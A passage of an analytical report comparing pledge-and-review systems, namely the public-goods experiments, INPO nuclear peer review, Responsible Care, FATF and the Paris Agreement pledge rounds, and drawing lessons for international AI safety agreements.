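A group can also counter the ratchet effect by agreeing on a common minimum. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which each player proposed a minimum first contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for everyone. Players could not then reduce their contributions for the rest of that game.

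The experiment measured cooperation on a scale from 0%, the selfish contribution, to 100%, the best one for the group. Players averaged 24.5% with the ratchet alone and 49.3% when the computer enforced the common minimum. A minimum that players were free to ignore brought no significant improvement overall. It looked promising in the first of the five games, but cooperation declined as players saw others giving less than the agreed amount. This suggests that an early success with a voluntary standard may not last if some parties can ignore it without consequences.

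Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared a common minimum with self-set pledges. Groups of four, whose members had different resources and stood to gain different amounts, negotiated contributions to a shared project in one of three ways. In the first, each player chose their own pledge. In the second, the players all had to agree on a list with a separate figure for each member. In the third, each player proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal took effect. Anyone could stay out of the negotiation.

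| What the players negotiated | Contributions with enforcement | Contributions without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Their own pledges | 45% | 34% |
| A separate figure for each member | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The percentages are shares of the contributions that would have been best for the group. A common minimum without enforcement did better than self-set pledges with enforcement.

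A common minimum makes each player's offer conditional on the others'. The player with the lowest proposal can raise it knowing that everyone else in the agreement must match the increase, and nobody has to give more than they proposed. With self-set pledges, a player who promises more gets nothing in return.

Negotiating a separate figure for each member could have worked almost as well as a common minimum, but with enforcement only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement. The two methods did equally well in a further test with identical players, where an equal split was the obvious deal.

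In a single experiment, Schmidt and Ockenfels found that self-set pledges averaged only 40% of the best level when they were enforceable. When they weren't, players pledged 65% of that level but contributed about half of what they had pledged.

The weakness of a common minimum in a large group is that the least willing member sets it. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that a few major economies could start with a common carbon price among themselves, then use border taxes and financial support to bring in others.

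### Why enforced pledges did better

Lippert and Tremewan's more encouraging result in Auckland came from a game in which the computer enforced accepted pledges and a single refusal cancelled the project. In Del Ponte and colleagues' game, players could exceed their pledges, or stay out of the agreement and still benefit if the others held back.

Enforcement accounts for only part of the difference. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, it raised contributions by 11 percentage points with self-set pledges but by 31 points with a common minimum. People seem to promise more when they are sure others will have to do their share. The Auckland players got this assurance from their power to refuse, a power that Harstad's bargaining model also assumes.

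Governments setting a new pledge under the Paris Agreement have neither a veto nor enforcement to protect them, and an AI company that publishes a strict framework is in much the same position with its rivals.

### What the games leave out

Supporters of pledge and review can reply that students playing anonymously for a few euros are a poor model of governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's participants played for money once and never had to face each other again, whereas a government has to deal with the same partners for decades and answer to critics at home. Del Ponte and colleagues accept that a country's reputation matters far more than the points in their game, although their players stayed in the same groups for up to 18 rounds.

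Cooperation is also harder in some ways outside the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that their players could compare pledges exactly, while countries express theirs in different terms. Free riding usually gets worse in larger groups. And when some countries restrict emissions, polluting industries may move to countries that don't. AI has fewer major players than climate change, but companies' safety promises are even harder to compare.

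The games also leave out learning, which may be a more important omission. The players in all of them knew from the start what a contribution would cost them and what it would bring. The experiments are therefore good evidence about free riding, but they can't test Sabel and Victor's idea that parties will promise more once they have found cheaper or better methods. This gap could matter a lot for AI safety, where many of the methods are new.

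### The case for negotiating a binding AI treaty now

Some writers on AI policy conclude from the climate experience that governments shouldn't spend years on voluntary pledges before seeking binding agreements. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) notes that governments needed 21 annual climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and that its central emissions targets still aren't binding. Perlo argues that AI is developing too quickly to repeat this process, and wants governments to open serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements and draft text they could use once the risks become clearer.

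Perlo responds to the objection that it is too early for binding commitments by pointing out that governments began working towards binding climate targets in 1995, several years before the scientific consensus was strong. But those talks led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified and under which many countries missed their targets. This history is at least as discouraging for binding treaties as for pledges. Perlo argues that this happened because negotiators paid too little attention to whether politicians at home would accept the deal, especially one that set no limits for China.

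Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review earlier proposals and recommend a treaty with these main parts:

- A threshold for the amount of computation that a developer uses to train a model. Anything above it would need strict oversight.
- Compulsory audits of the models, of the developer's information security, and of how the developer manages risk.
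- An international network of government AI safety institutes with the power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

They call this a conditional treaty, though the condition is the level of risk and not what other parties do.

A computation threshold has some of the advantages of a common carbon price, because it is a single number that applies to everyone and that inspectors can measure. But it goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers want to revise it every couple of months. A binding treaty would therefore still need regular reviews. Current tests also can't establish that a model is safe, and a treaty can't by itself solve that problem for its auditors.

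### Would the important states join?

The main objection is that a strict treaty would leave out the states that matter most. The Harvard International Review article raises this possibility for the Council of Europe's legally binding 2024 convention on AI, which it compares with Kyoto. Perlo observes that a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the development of the most advanced AI. An AI treaty without those two could miss an even larger share of the problem than Kyoto did.

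Events in 2026 have strengthened the objection. In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China were missing from a coalition of 21 countries seeking stronger international oversight. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

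The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, is still pressing for an international framework, which he wants governments to develop within a year and back with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts his appeal with a mainly self-regulatory agreement that several technology executives signed with Trump in September.

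Treaty supporters could try to make joining less risky. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points to START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. START had detailed rules for checking compliance, but it was limited to 15 years and let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. A government may accept strict obligations more readily if it knows it can leave.

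They could also make staying out less attractive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop the development of superintelligence in other countries. This might work on a small country that depends on imported chips. It would be much harder to pressure the United States or China, and without them the other members might not control enough of the chip supply to pressure anyone.

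## The view that review works only when something enforces it

On the third view of pledge and review, reviews change what parties do when a bad result has consequences for them. This can happen in a voluntary system, even if no treaty compels a party to do anything. Its insurer may charge it more, banks may stop lending to it, or a regulator may close its plant. Without such consequences, reviews mostly produce documents, such as policies and self-assessments, that describe good practice without bringing it about.

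The enforcer can be outside the review system and doesn't have to be a government. Companies can still write their own standards and inspect each other, as long as someone with power over them acts on the findings. If this view is right, two industries with similar programmes should get different results when only one has an enforcer.

The American nuclear and chemical industries come close to providing that comparison. Each set up a programme after a disaster damaged the reputation of every company in the industry. Both are also a closer parallel to AI companies than any climate treaty is.

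### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial plant has belonged to it since. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO holds them to higher standards that it writes with the industry.

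INPO describes its own methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

1. About every two years, a team visits the plant. It includes INPO's staff and people who do similar jobs at other plants.
2. The team compares what it sees with the standards and briefs the company's chief executive in person.
3. The company receives a written report and an overall numerical rating.
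4. The company corrects the problems, and INPO checks that it has done so. Between visits INPO follows the plant's performance data and steps in if they get worse.
5. If the company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the company's membership.

INPO combines peer review with expert review. It has about 305 permanent employees and expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Members fund nearly all of its annual budget of about $110 million.

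INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but the industry's collective insurer receives the reports, and the results affect members' premiums. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant that refused INPO's inspections. American law also makes nuclear companies share the cost of a very large accident, so each has a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant.

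The NRC doesn't routinely get the plant reports. But if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about INPO in 1994, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had by then twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC made its own inspections, and one ended in a shutdown.

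### What happened at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could and couldn't do by itself. According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, INPO inspectors found 431 shortcomings there in late 1985, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the company that ran the plant, calling its standards "unacceptably low". Pate warned that nothing would improve until the chairman personally pressed for change.

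Little changed for more than a year. Then, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty and playing video games. The company was soon spending $5 million a month on replacement electricity.

Even then the company planned to keep most of the same managers. Pate attacked the plan in a January 1988 report that became public. The company's president resigned within weeks and its chairman retired in April. The plant didn't restart until April 1989.

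INPO had found the problem well before the shutdown, while an NRC report as late as June 1986 described the plant's staff as well qualified and positive about safety. But INPO's private criticism, addressed to the company's top leadership, didn't fix the problem. The NRC's shutdown order made the failure expensive, and the INPO report then helped to remove the people responsible, so each seems to have needed the other. The threat of a shutdown was also unpredictable, because in the mid-1980s the NRC had no guidelines for when to close a plant and left others with similar problems running.

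### How much of the improvement came from INPO?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). At the end of 2024, the typical plant was available more than 93% of the time. Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

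The numbers are less conclusive than they look. A reactor that runs reliably is probably also better managed, but reliability isn't the same as safety, and owners have a financial reason to want it. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout. And every operator joined INPO, so there are no similar companies outside it to compare with its members.

People who know INPO also disagree about why it works. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and tough private peer reviews, and explicitly not penalties or federal authority. Slides published by CSIS, an American think tank, list full attendance at the annual conference for chief executives among INPO's strengths. Embarrassment in front of peers may well be a strong motive, but every chief executive there also runs a plant that the NRC can close and that needs insurance, so INPO's record can't show how well embarrassment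 would work alone.

### Responsible Care: a similar code without penalties

The chemical industry's programme exposed companies to embarrassment but had no regulator behind it. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against chemical companies in general. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, which it made a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

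The codes required companies to set up management practices but set no performance targets. For example, a company had to have a waste-reduction programme, but it chose how much waste to cut. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it had never expelled one over the scheme when King and Lenox studied it.

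King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using a federal register in which American factories report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type.

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than similar companies and then improved about 0.045 standard deviations a year more slowly. In a second calculation, non-members sped up their yearly emissions cuts by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members by only about 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress that Responsible Care had not caused.

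King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership made companies worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at changes within each company, though that test was weak because few companies had joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. But King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up its members' progress.

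Companies chose whether to join, which makes any such comparison hard to interpret. If companies with plants that are hard to clean up join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

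An earlier manuscript by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, also titled *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the correction with the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it worthwhile for Dow to join Responsible Care. That would also bring Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so any change in that plant's pollution is more likely to be an effect of membership. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant. The manuscript used a somewhat smaller sample. Only some of its calculations showed an increase in pollution, and none showed an average reduction. The finding that members didn't improve faster is therefore more secure than the 15.9% figure.

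King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme might increase pollution because membership works like insurance. Outsiders who can't tell good companies from bad ones may trust any member, which takes pressure off the worst companies.

### Accidents fell anyway

The best evidence against the third view also comes from Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, when the programme still had no outside checks. They estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that would have saved about $180 million a year.

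The same programme, which had no penalties for either problem, apparently reduced accidents but had no effect on pollution. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Advice is useful to companies that already want to avoid a problem. This fits Sabel and Victor's idea of learning from review in climate policy, but limits it to problems where the reviewed party bears much of the harm.

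The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in members' accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that only the early years brought gains, or that other companies caught up.

### Adding outside inspectors

The trade association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996 to make the programme stricter, but these weren't audits and didn't look for breaches of regulations. Two years later, a campaign group tested whether plants would share the information the programme required them to make public, and only a quarter were willing and able to.

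From 2005, every member had to hire an independent auditor to certify its management practices and renew the certificate every three years. Economists could compare how members and non-members changed after that date. If certification worked, members should have improved more than non-members.

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Toxic emissions | None that the study could detect |
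| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Number and severity of accidents | Not statistically significant |

The emissions result is from Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, and the accident result is from Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Both studies also accounted for companies choosing to join. They could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

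Honest inspectors, then, may not be enough. Responsible Care's inspectors certified how a company was managed, and a company with excellent procedures can still decide not to buy cleaner equipment. King argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial checks as well as pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. Responsible Care added the checks, but a company that failed them still risked little more than losing its membership.

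### When banks do the punishing

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a body of governments, founded by the G7 in 1989, that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It calls its reviews mutual evaluations. Because its standards are common rules, its record is useful here as evidence about review but provides little evidence about self-set pledges.

1. The country describes its laws and how it applies them.
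2. Experts from other governments compare the laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit for about two weeks to judge whether the system works in practice.
3. The member governments discuss the report, agree on the ratings and publish it.
4. A country with very poor ratings usually gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and agree a plan with deadlines.
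5. The country leaves the list once it has finished the plan and a visiting team has confirmed the changes.

The FATF also keeps a separate black list of the most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, and asks governments to take stronger measures against them. The FATF can't fine anyone. Most of the punishment comes from banks and investors, who treat business with a listed country as riskier and more expensive.

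Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that banks moved money away from listed countries and that listing substantially increased the number of countries with laws on terrorist financing. The International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated from data on 89 emerging and developing countries that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Some of this very large effect may reflect other troubles that a country had when the FATF listed it, but even a much smaller loss would concern a finance minister.

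But changing the law is easier than making it work. In a 2022 report on its own standards, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Nearly all the countries it had assessed still did poorly or only moderately well at getting banks and other businesses to prevent the crimes. Critics call this box-ticking. Penalizing countries for missing laws gets them to pass those laws, but it may do little to reduce crime if inspectors find crime harder to measure.

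Critics also say the FATF is harder on weak countries than on powerful ones. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens were more likely to insist on proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Yet the United States has never been on the grey list. In 2024 the FATF changed its rules to concentrate more on richer countries and give the poorest more time.

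### The anti-bribery reviews

Governments that have joined the OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials review each other in much the same way, through the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. In successive rounds, they have examined each country's laws, then how it applies them, and then whether it prosecutes companies. Two governments lead each review. The country under review can't veto the report, and it must later report what it has done about the recommendations. If it does too little, the group can write to its ministers, send a delegation or issue a public warning, but the group has no list comparable to the FATF's that drives away investors.

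Strong criticism has sometimes worked. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The working group sent a team back and in 2008 sharply criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws. It warned that business partners might need to make extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed a much stricter law in 2010. Pressure at home and from American prosecutors, who were also pursuing BAE, makes it hard to say how much the review contributed.

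In general, American prosecutors may have mattered more than the reviews. Kaczmarek and Newman found in *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011) that countries became about twenty times as likely to enforce their own bribery laws once the United States had prosecuted a case involving them. Many countries still do little to enforce these laws. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International rated only two of 47 major exporting countries, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers.

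A system that depends on one strong enforcer is at risk if that enforcer loses interest. In February 2025, for example, President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on most new investigations under the American foreign bribery law.

### Do penalties make people hide problems?

Inspectors need people to talk openly about what goes wrong, and people may stop if their answers can cost their employer money. INPO believes plant staff would be less frank with its inspectors if outsiders could use the reports against the company, so its members agree to keep the reports private and to avoid using them in lawsuits.

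An AI company could hide problems without lying to an inspector. If a bad test result would delay a release, the company might run fewer tests or try less hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Its report could then be accurate but leave out dangers that more thorough testing would have found.

But INPO doesn't protect its members from all consequences. The insurer sees the reports, and the regulator hears about unreported breaches of the law. INPO withholds the results mainly from the public and the press, who might punish a company just for admitting a problem. This compromise leaves people living near a plant knowing less about its safety. In 1988 the governor of Pennsylvania had to order INPO and Peach Bottom's operator to release their files on the plant. The operator appealed, and the state didn't reach an agreement on access until February 1989.

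Penalties can also drive parties away, as fines did with some players in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment. Whether this happens depends on what a party loses by leaving. A nuclear company outside INPO would struggle to get insurance, and the FATF can list countries that aren't members. A chemical company could leave its trade association and keep selling chemicals. Expelling the worst polluters from Responsible Care would have protected its reputation but also freed them from its codes.

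### What the more successful programmes had in common

| Programme | Who can act on a bad result | Cost of staying out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Insurer, and the regulator if a company breaks the law | High | Plants became far more reliable |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association, which didn't use its power | Low | Fewer accidents at first, no visible benefit for pollution |
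| Responsible Care from 2005 | The trade association, with outside auditors | Low | No clear further benefit |
| FATF | Banks, investors and other governments | High | Many new laws, weaker results in practice |
| OECD anti-bribery reviews | Mainly other governments' prosecutors | Moderate | Better laws, little enforcement in many countries |

The pattern broadly supports the third view. INPO and the FATF had the most influence, and in both cases someone outside the review could impose serious consequences for failure. The accident results are the main exception. The FATF's record also suggests that parties improve what the reviewer measures, which may be easier to change than the underlying problem.

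The nuclear and chemical industries also differed in ways other than enforcement. King and Lenox point out that INPO had far fewer companies to deal with and that regulation limited competition between them. A power company could tell a neighbour how it had fixed a faulty valve without losing customers. When a US government commission considered an INPO for offshore oil drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, it saw similar obstacles. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission thought that oil companies, like nuclear companies, shared a reputation and needed government permission, but that other differences would make the model harder to transfer. The nuclear industry had only 26 companies at 66 sites.

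Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one would probably hurt them all. But AI companies compete fiercely, and a detailed account of how one tests or secures its models could help a rival. They also have no common insurer that reads every review. Some laws now back their safety frameworks, but the companies don't generally need a licence to train or release a model.

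## Do pledges rise from one round to the next? The climate record

The Paris Agreement is the largest pledge-and-review system that governments have built, and it has no penalties. Its members have made three rounds of pledges, in 2015, 2020 to 2022, and 2025 to 2026. Their stated targets have become more ambitious, but it is harder to tell whether this has lowered emissions, because solar and wind power became much cheaper over the same years.

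### Why Kyoto's negotiated targets gave way

The Kyoto Protocol failed mainly for lack of participation. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries. Kyoto set none, and within a decade China had become the world's largest emitter. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

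Compliance was better than this history suggests. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the first round met their obligations. Nine of them had emitted more than their targets allowed and bought credits to cover the excess. The collapse of Soviet-era industry had made many of the targets easy to meet. Countries can comply well with a negotiated treaty, as with voluntary pledges, and still have little effect on global emissions.

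At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on new negotiated targets and began listing their own pledges instead. The Paris Agreement made this pledging a repeating cycle.

### The Paris cycle step by step

1. **Pledge (Article 4).** Every five years each government submits a "nationally determined contribution", which is its climate pledge. It must adopt policies aimed at meeting the pledge, but the treaty doesn't oblige it to succeed.
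2. **Progression (Article 4).** Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". The government decides for itself what counts as progression.
3. **Report (Article 13).** Every two years the government reports its emissions and its progress towards the pledge. The first of these reports was due at the end of 2024 and the second is due on 31 December 2026. The poorest countries and small islands may report when they can.
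4. **Expert review (Article 13).** A team of specialists checks the report and recommends ways to improve it.
5. **Questions from other governments (Article 13).** The government presents its progress at a public session, where others can question it.
6. **Stocktake (Article 14).** Every five years governments assess their collective progress. They finished the first stocktake in 2023, and the next ends in 2028.
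7. **Compliance committee (Article 15).** Twelve specialists can contact a government that has failed to submit a pledge or a required report. The treaty tells them to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

Nobody in this cycle has the job of telling a government that its pledge is too weak. The rules forbid the expert teams to judge whether a pledge is adequate, the stocktake assesses countries only collectively, and the committee can follow up on a missing pledge but not on a weak one. Under Japan's 1991 plan, visiting experts would have reported on whether each country's pledge was appropriate. The Paris Agreement leaves that work to outsiders such as Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates governments' targets and policies.

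### Three rounds of pledges

| Round | Submitted early or on time | Submitted later | Projected warming by 2100 if governments keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 147 parties by 1 October 2015 | 187 by December 2015 | – |
| 2020–2022 | 75 by the end of 2020 | About 150 by November 2021 | 2.7°C in 2021 |
| 2025–2026 | 13 by 10 February 2025 | 163 by 9 November 2026 | 2.6°C in 2026 |

The projections for the two later rounds come from the annual Emissions Gap Reports of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), and changes in method make them only roughly comparable. The dates also differ slightly in meaning, since October 2015 was the cut-off for the UN's first tally and February 2025 was a formal deadline.

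The pandemic delayed the 2020 round, along with the conference in Glasgow that was meant to conclude it. UNEP calculated in 2021 that the new pledges would take about 7.5% off projected emissions in 2030. Governments at Glasgow knew this wasn't enough and asked each other to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year. Only 24 countries had submitted new or updated plans by the following October, and UNEP estimated that the pledges made since Glasgow would lower 2030 emissions by less than 1%.

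In the latest round, 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline, including the United States, which was already leaving the Paris Agreement. By 30 September 2025, 64 parties, accounting for about 30% of global emissions, had submitted pledges to the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), according to its *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 128 parties with pledges by the end of the year and more than 50 that had postponed theirs to 2026. The total reached 163 on 9 November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for that month's climate conference.

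So most governments do eventually submit, even when more is asked of them than before, which supports the hopeful view on participation. But the delays mean that anyone adding up the pledges on schedule has to guess what the missing ones will contain.

### A bigger number can mean the same pace

A later target can look more ambitious without requiring faster cuts. Suppose a country pledges in 2020 to cut its emissions 30% below their 2020 level by 2030, and then pledges in 2025 to reach 45% below that level by 2035. The second target is 50% larger, but both require average cuts of 3 percentage points a year.

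In the latest round, the International Energy Agency found that the 2035 pledges don't imply faster yearly emissions reductions than the 2030 ones (*The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*). A government whose pledge doesn't speed up its reductions can still claim to have met the progression rule.

A government can also weaken a pledge by changing the baseline. Brazil first promised to emit 43% less in 2030 than in 2005. It kept that percentage in its December 2020 pledge, but had by then revised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The new pledge therefore allowed it to emit about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Nobody in the Paris system could reject the pledge, and Brazil corrected it only in 2023, after a change of government.

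Pledges have improved more in what they cover. Among the 64 parties in the UN's 2025 synthesis, 89% had targets for their whole economy, up from 81% in their previous pledges. A whole-economy target is harder to evade, because a country with a target only for power stations can let emissions from transport or farming rise.

### What lowered the projections?

Official texts give the Paris Agreement a good deal of credit for lowering expected warming. The draft for the 2026 conference states that it has fallen from "more than 4 °C according to some projections" to about 2.6°C. But the first figure is a high estimate from before Paris, and the second assumes that every government fulfils its pledges. UNEP estimates that current policies would lead to 2.8°C.

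The UN secretariat has made a similar comparison for emissions. According to Greentech Lead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*, forecasters before the Paris Agreement expected emissions to rise by 20% to 48% by 2035. The pledges available in November 2025 implied a fall of about 12% from 2019 levels. The difference is large, but it includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2015, such as the price of solar panels.

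From 2024 to 2025, UNEP's projection of warming based on pledges fell by 0.3°C, to 2.3–2.5°C. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, a new method accounted for a third of the fall, and UNEP credited the rest to updated plans and new measures. UNEP also expected the American withdrawal to cancel 0.1°C of the fall. It concluded in *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that the new pledges themselves had "barely moved the needle".

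In October 2026 the projection rose back to 2.6°C. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. UNEP's projections also rose by about 0.2°C between 2022 and 2024, when few governments had weakened their pledges. Changes of a tenth or two of a degree from one year to the next are therefore weak evidence that ambition has changed.

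Emissions have grown more slowly than forecasters expected. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives several reasons. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

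The credit can't be divided neatly between policy and technology. Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany subsidized them and China built huge factories to make them, and both had begun well before the Paris Agreement. The agreement may have helped by persuading investors that demand would last, but cheap solar power would probably have reduced emissions without it.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) is gloomier about recent years and finds that global action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its projections show how much depends on promises about the distant future:

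| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue their current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their formal long-term targets | 2.1°C |
| Meet every target they have announced, including net zero | 1.9°C |

Only 0.1°C of the improvement in the outlook comes from targets that today's leaders might be held accountable for. Nearly all the rest comes from targets for mid-century or later, when those leaders will have left office.

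Climate Action Tracker also has to allow for pledges that require nothing. If a country's target is weaker than what its existing policies will deliver, the project uses the policies instead. China's wind and solar pledge was one of these. In 2020 it promised at least 1,200 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, and it passed that level in 2024. Critics of self-set pledges would expect a promise this easy, but China still built wind and solar power at a record pace.

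### Why one UN report gives 6% and another 11 to 15%

Two UN bodies added up the new pledges in October 2026 and published what look like very different totals. UNEP found that the pledges would cut global emissions by 11–15% by 2035. Six days later, the UN climate secretariat put the cut at 6%, or 9% if governments also met their conditional targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. (Conditional climate targets mostly depend on foreign money or technology, and less often on what other countries pledge.)

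Most of the difference comes from the starting year. UNEP measures from 2025 and the secretariat from 2019, when emissions were lower. A rough calculation puts the two on the same footing:

1. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases.
2. A cut of 11–15% would leave between 49.6 and 52.0 billion tonnes in 2035.
3. If emissions had grown by 0.8% a year since 2019, they would have been about 55.7 billion tonnes in that year.
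4. The 2035 level is therefore about 7–11% below 2019.

That is close to the secretariat's 6–9%. The remaining difference could easily come from how each body treats countries without a new pledge.

Coverage also explains why the secretariat's own estimate fell sharply. It estimated a 10% cut in emissions for 2035 in October 2025, 12% in November 2025 and 6% a year later. The first estimate relied on modelling for the many pledges that hadn't arrived, and both 2025 estimates still included the United States. The 2026 synthesis uses 127 pledges from 154 parties, as UNFCCC notes. (The European Union and its 27 members submit one pledge between them.) Those parties produce 71% of global emissions. The smaller estimated cut therefore doesn't mean the other governments halved their pledges.

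UNEP also changed the path it measures the pledges against. The old path kept warming to about 1.5°C throughout, which is no longer possible. The new one lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. The shortfall in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new path and would have been 25 billion against the old one, so this change alone reduced the gap by more than a third.

Both reports find the pledges far too weak by all of these measures. The new path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or about 5.7% a year, but the pledges imply cuts of only 1.2–1.6% a year.

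### The American withdrawal

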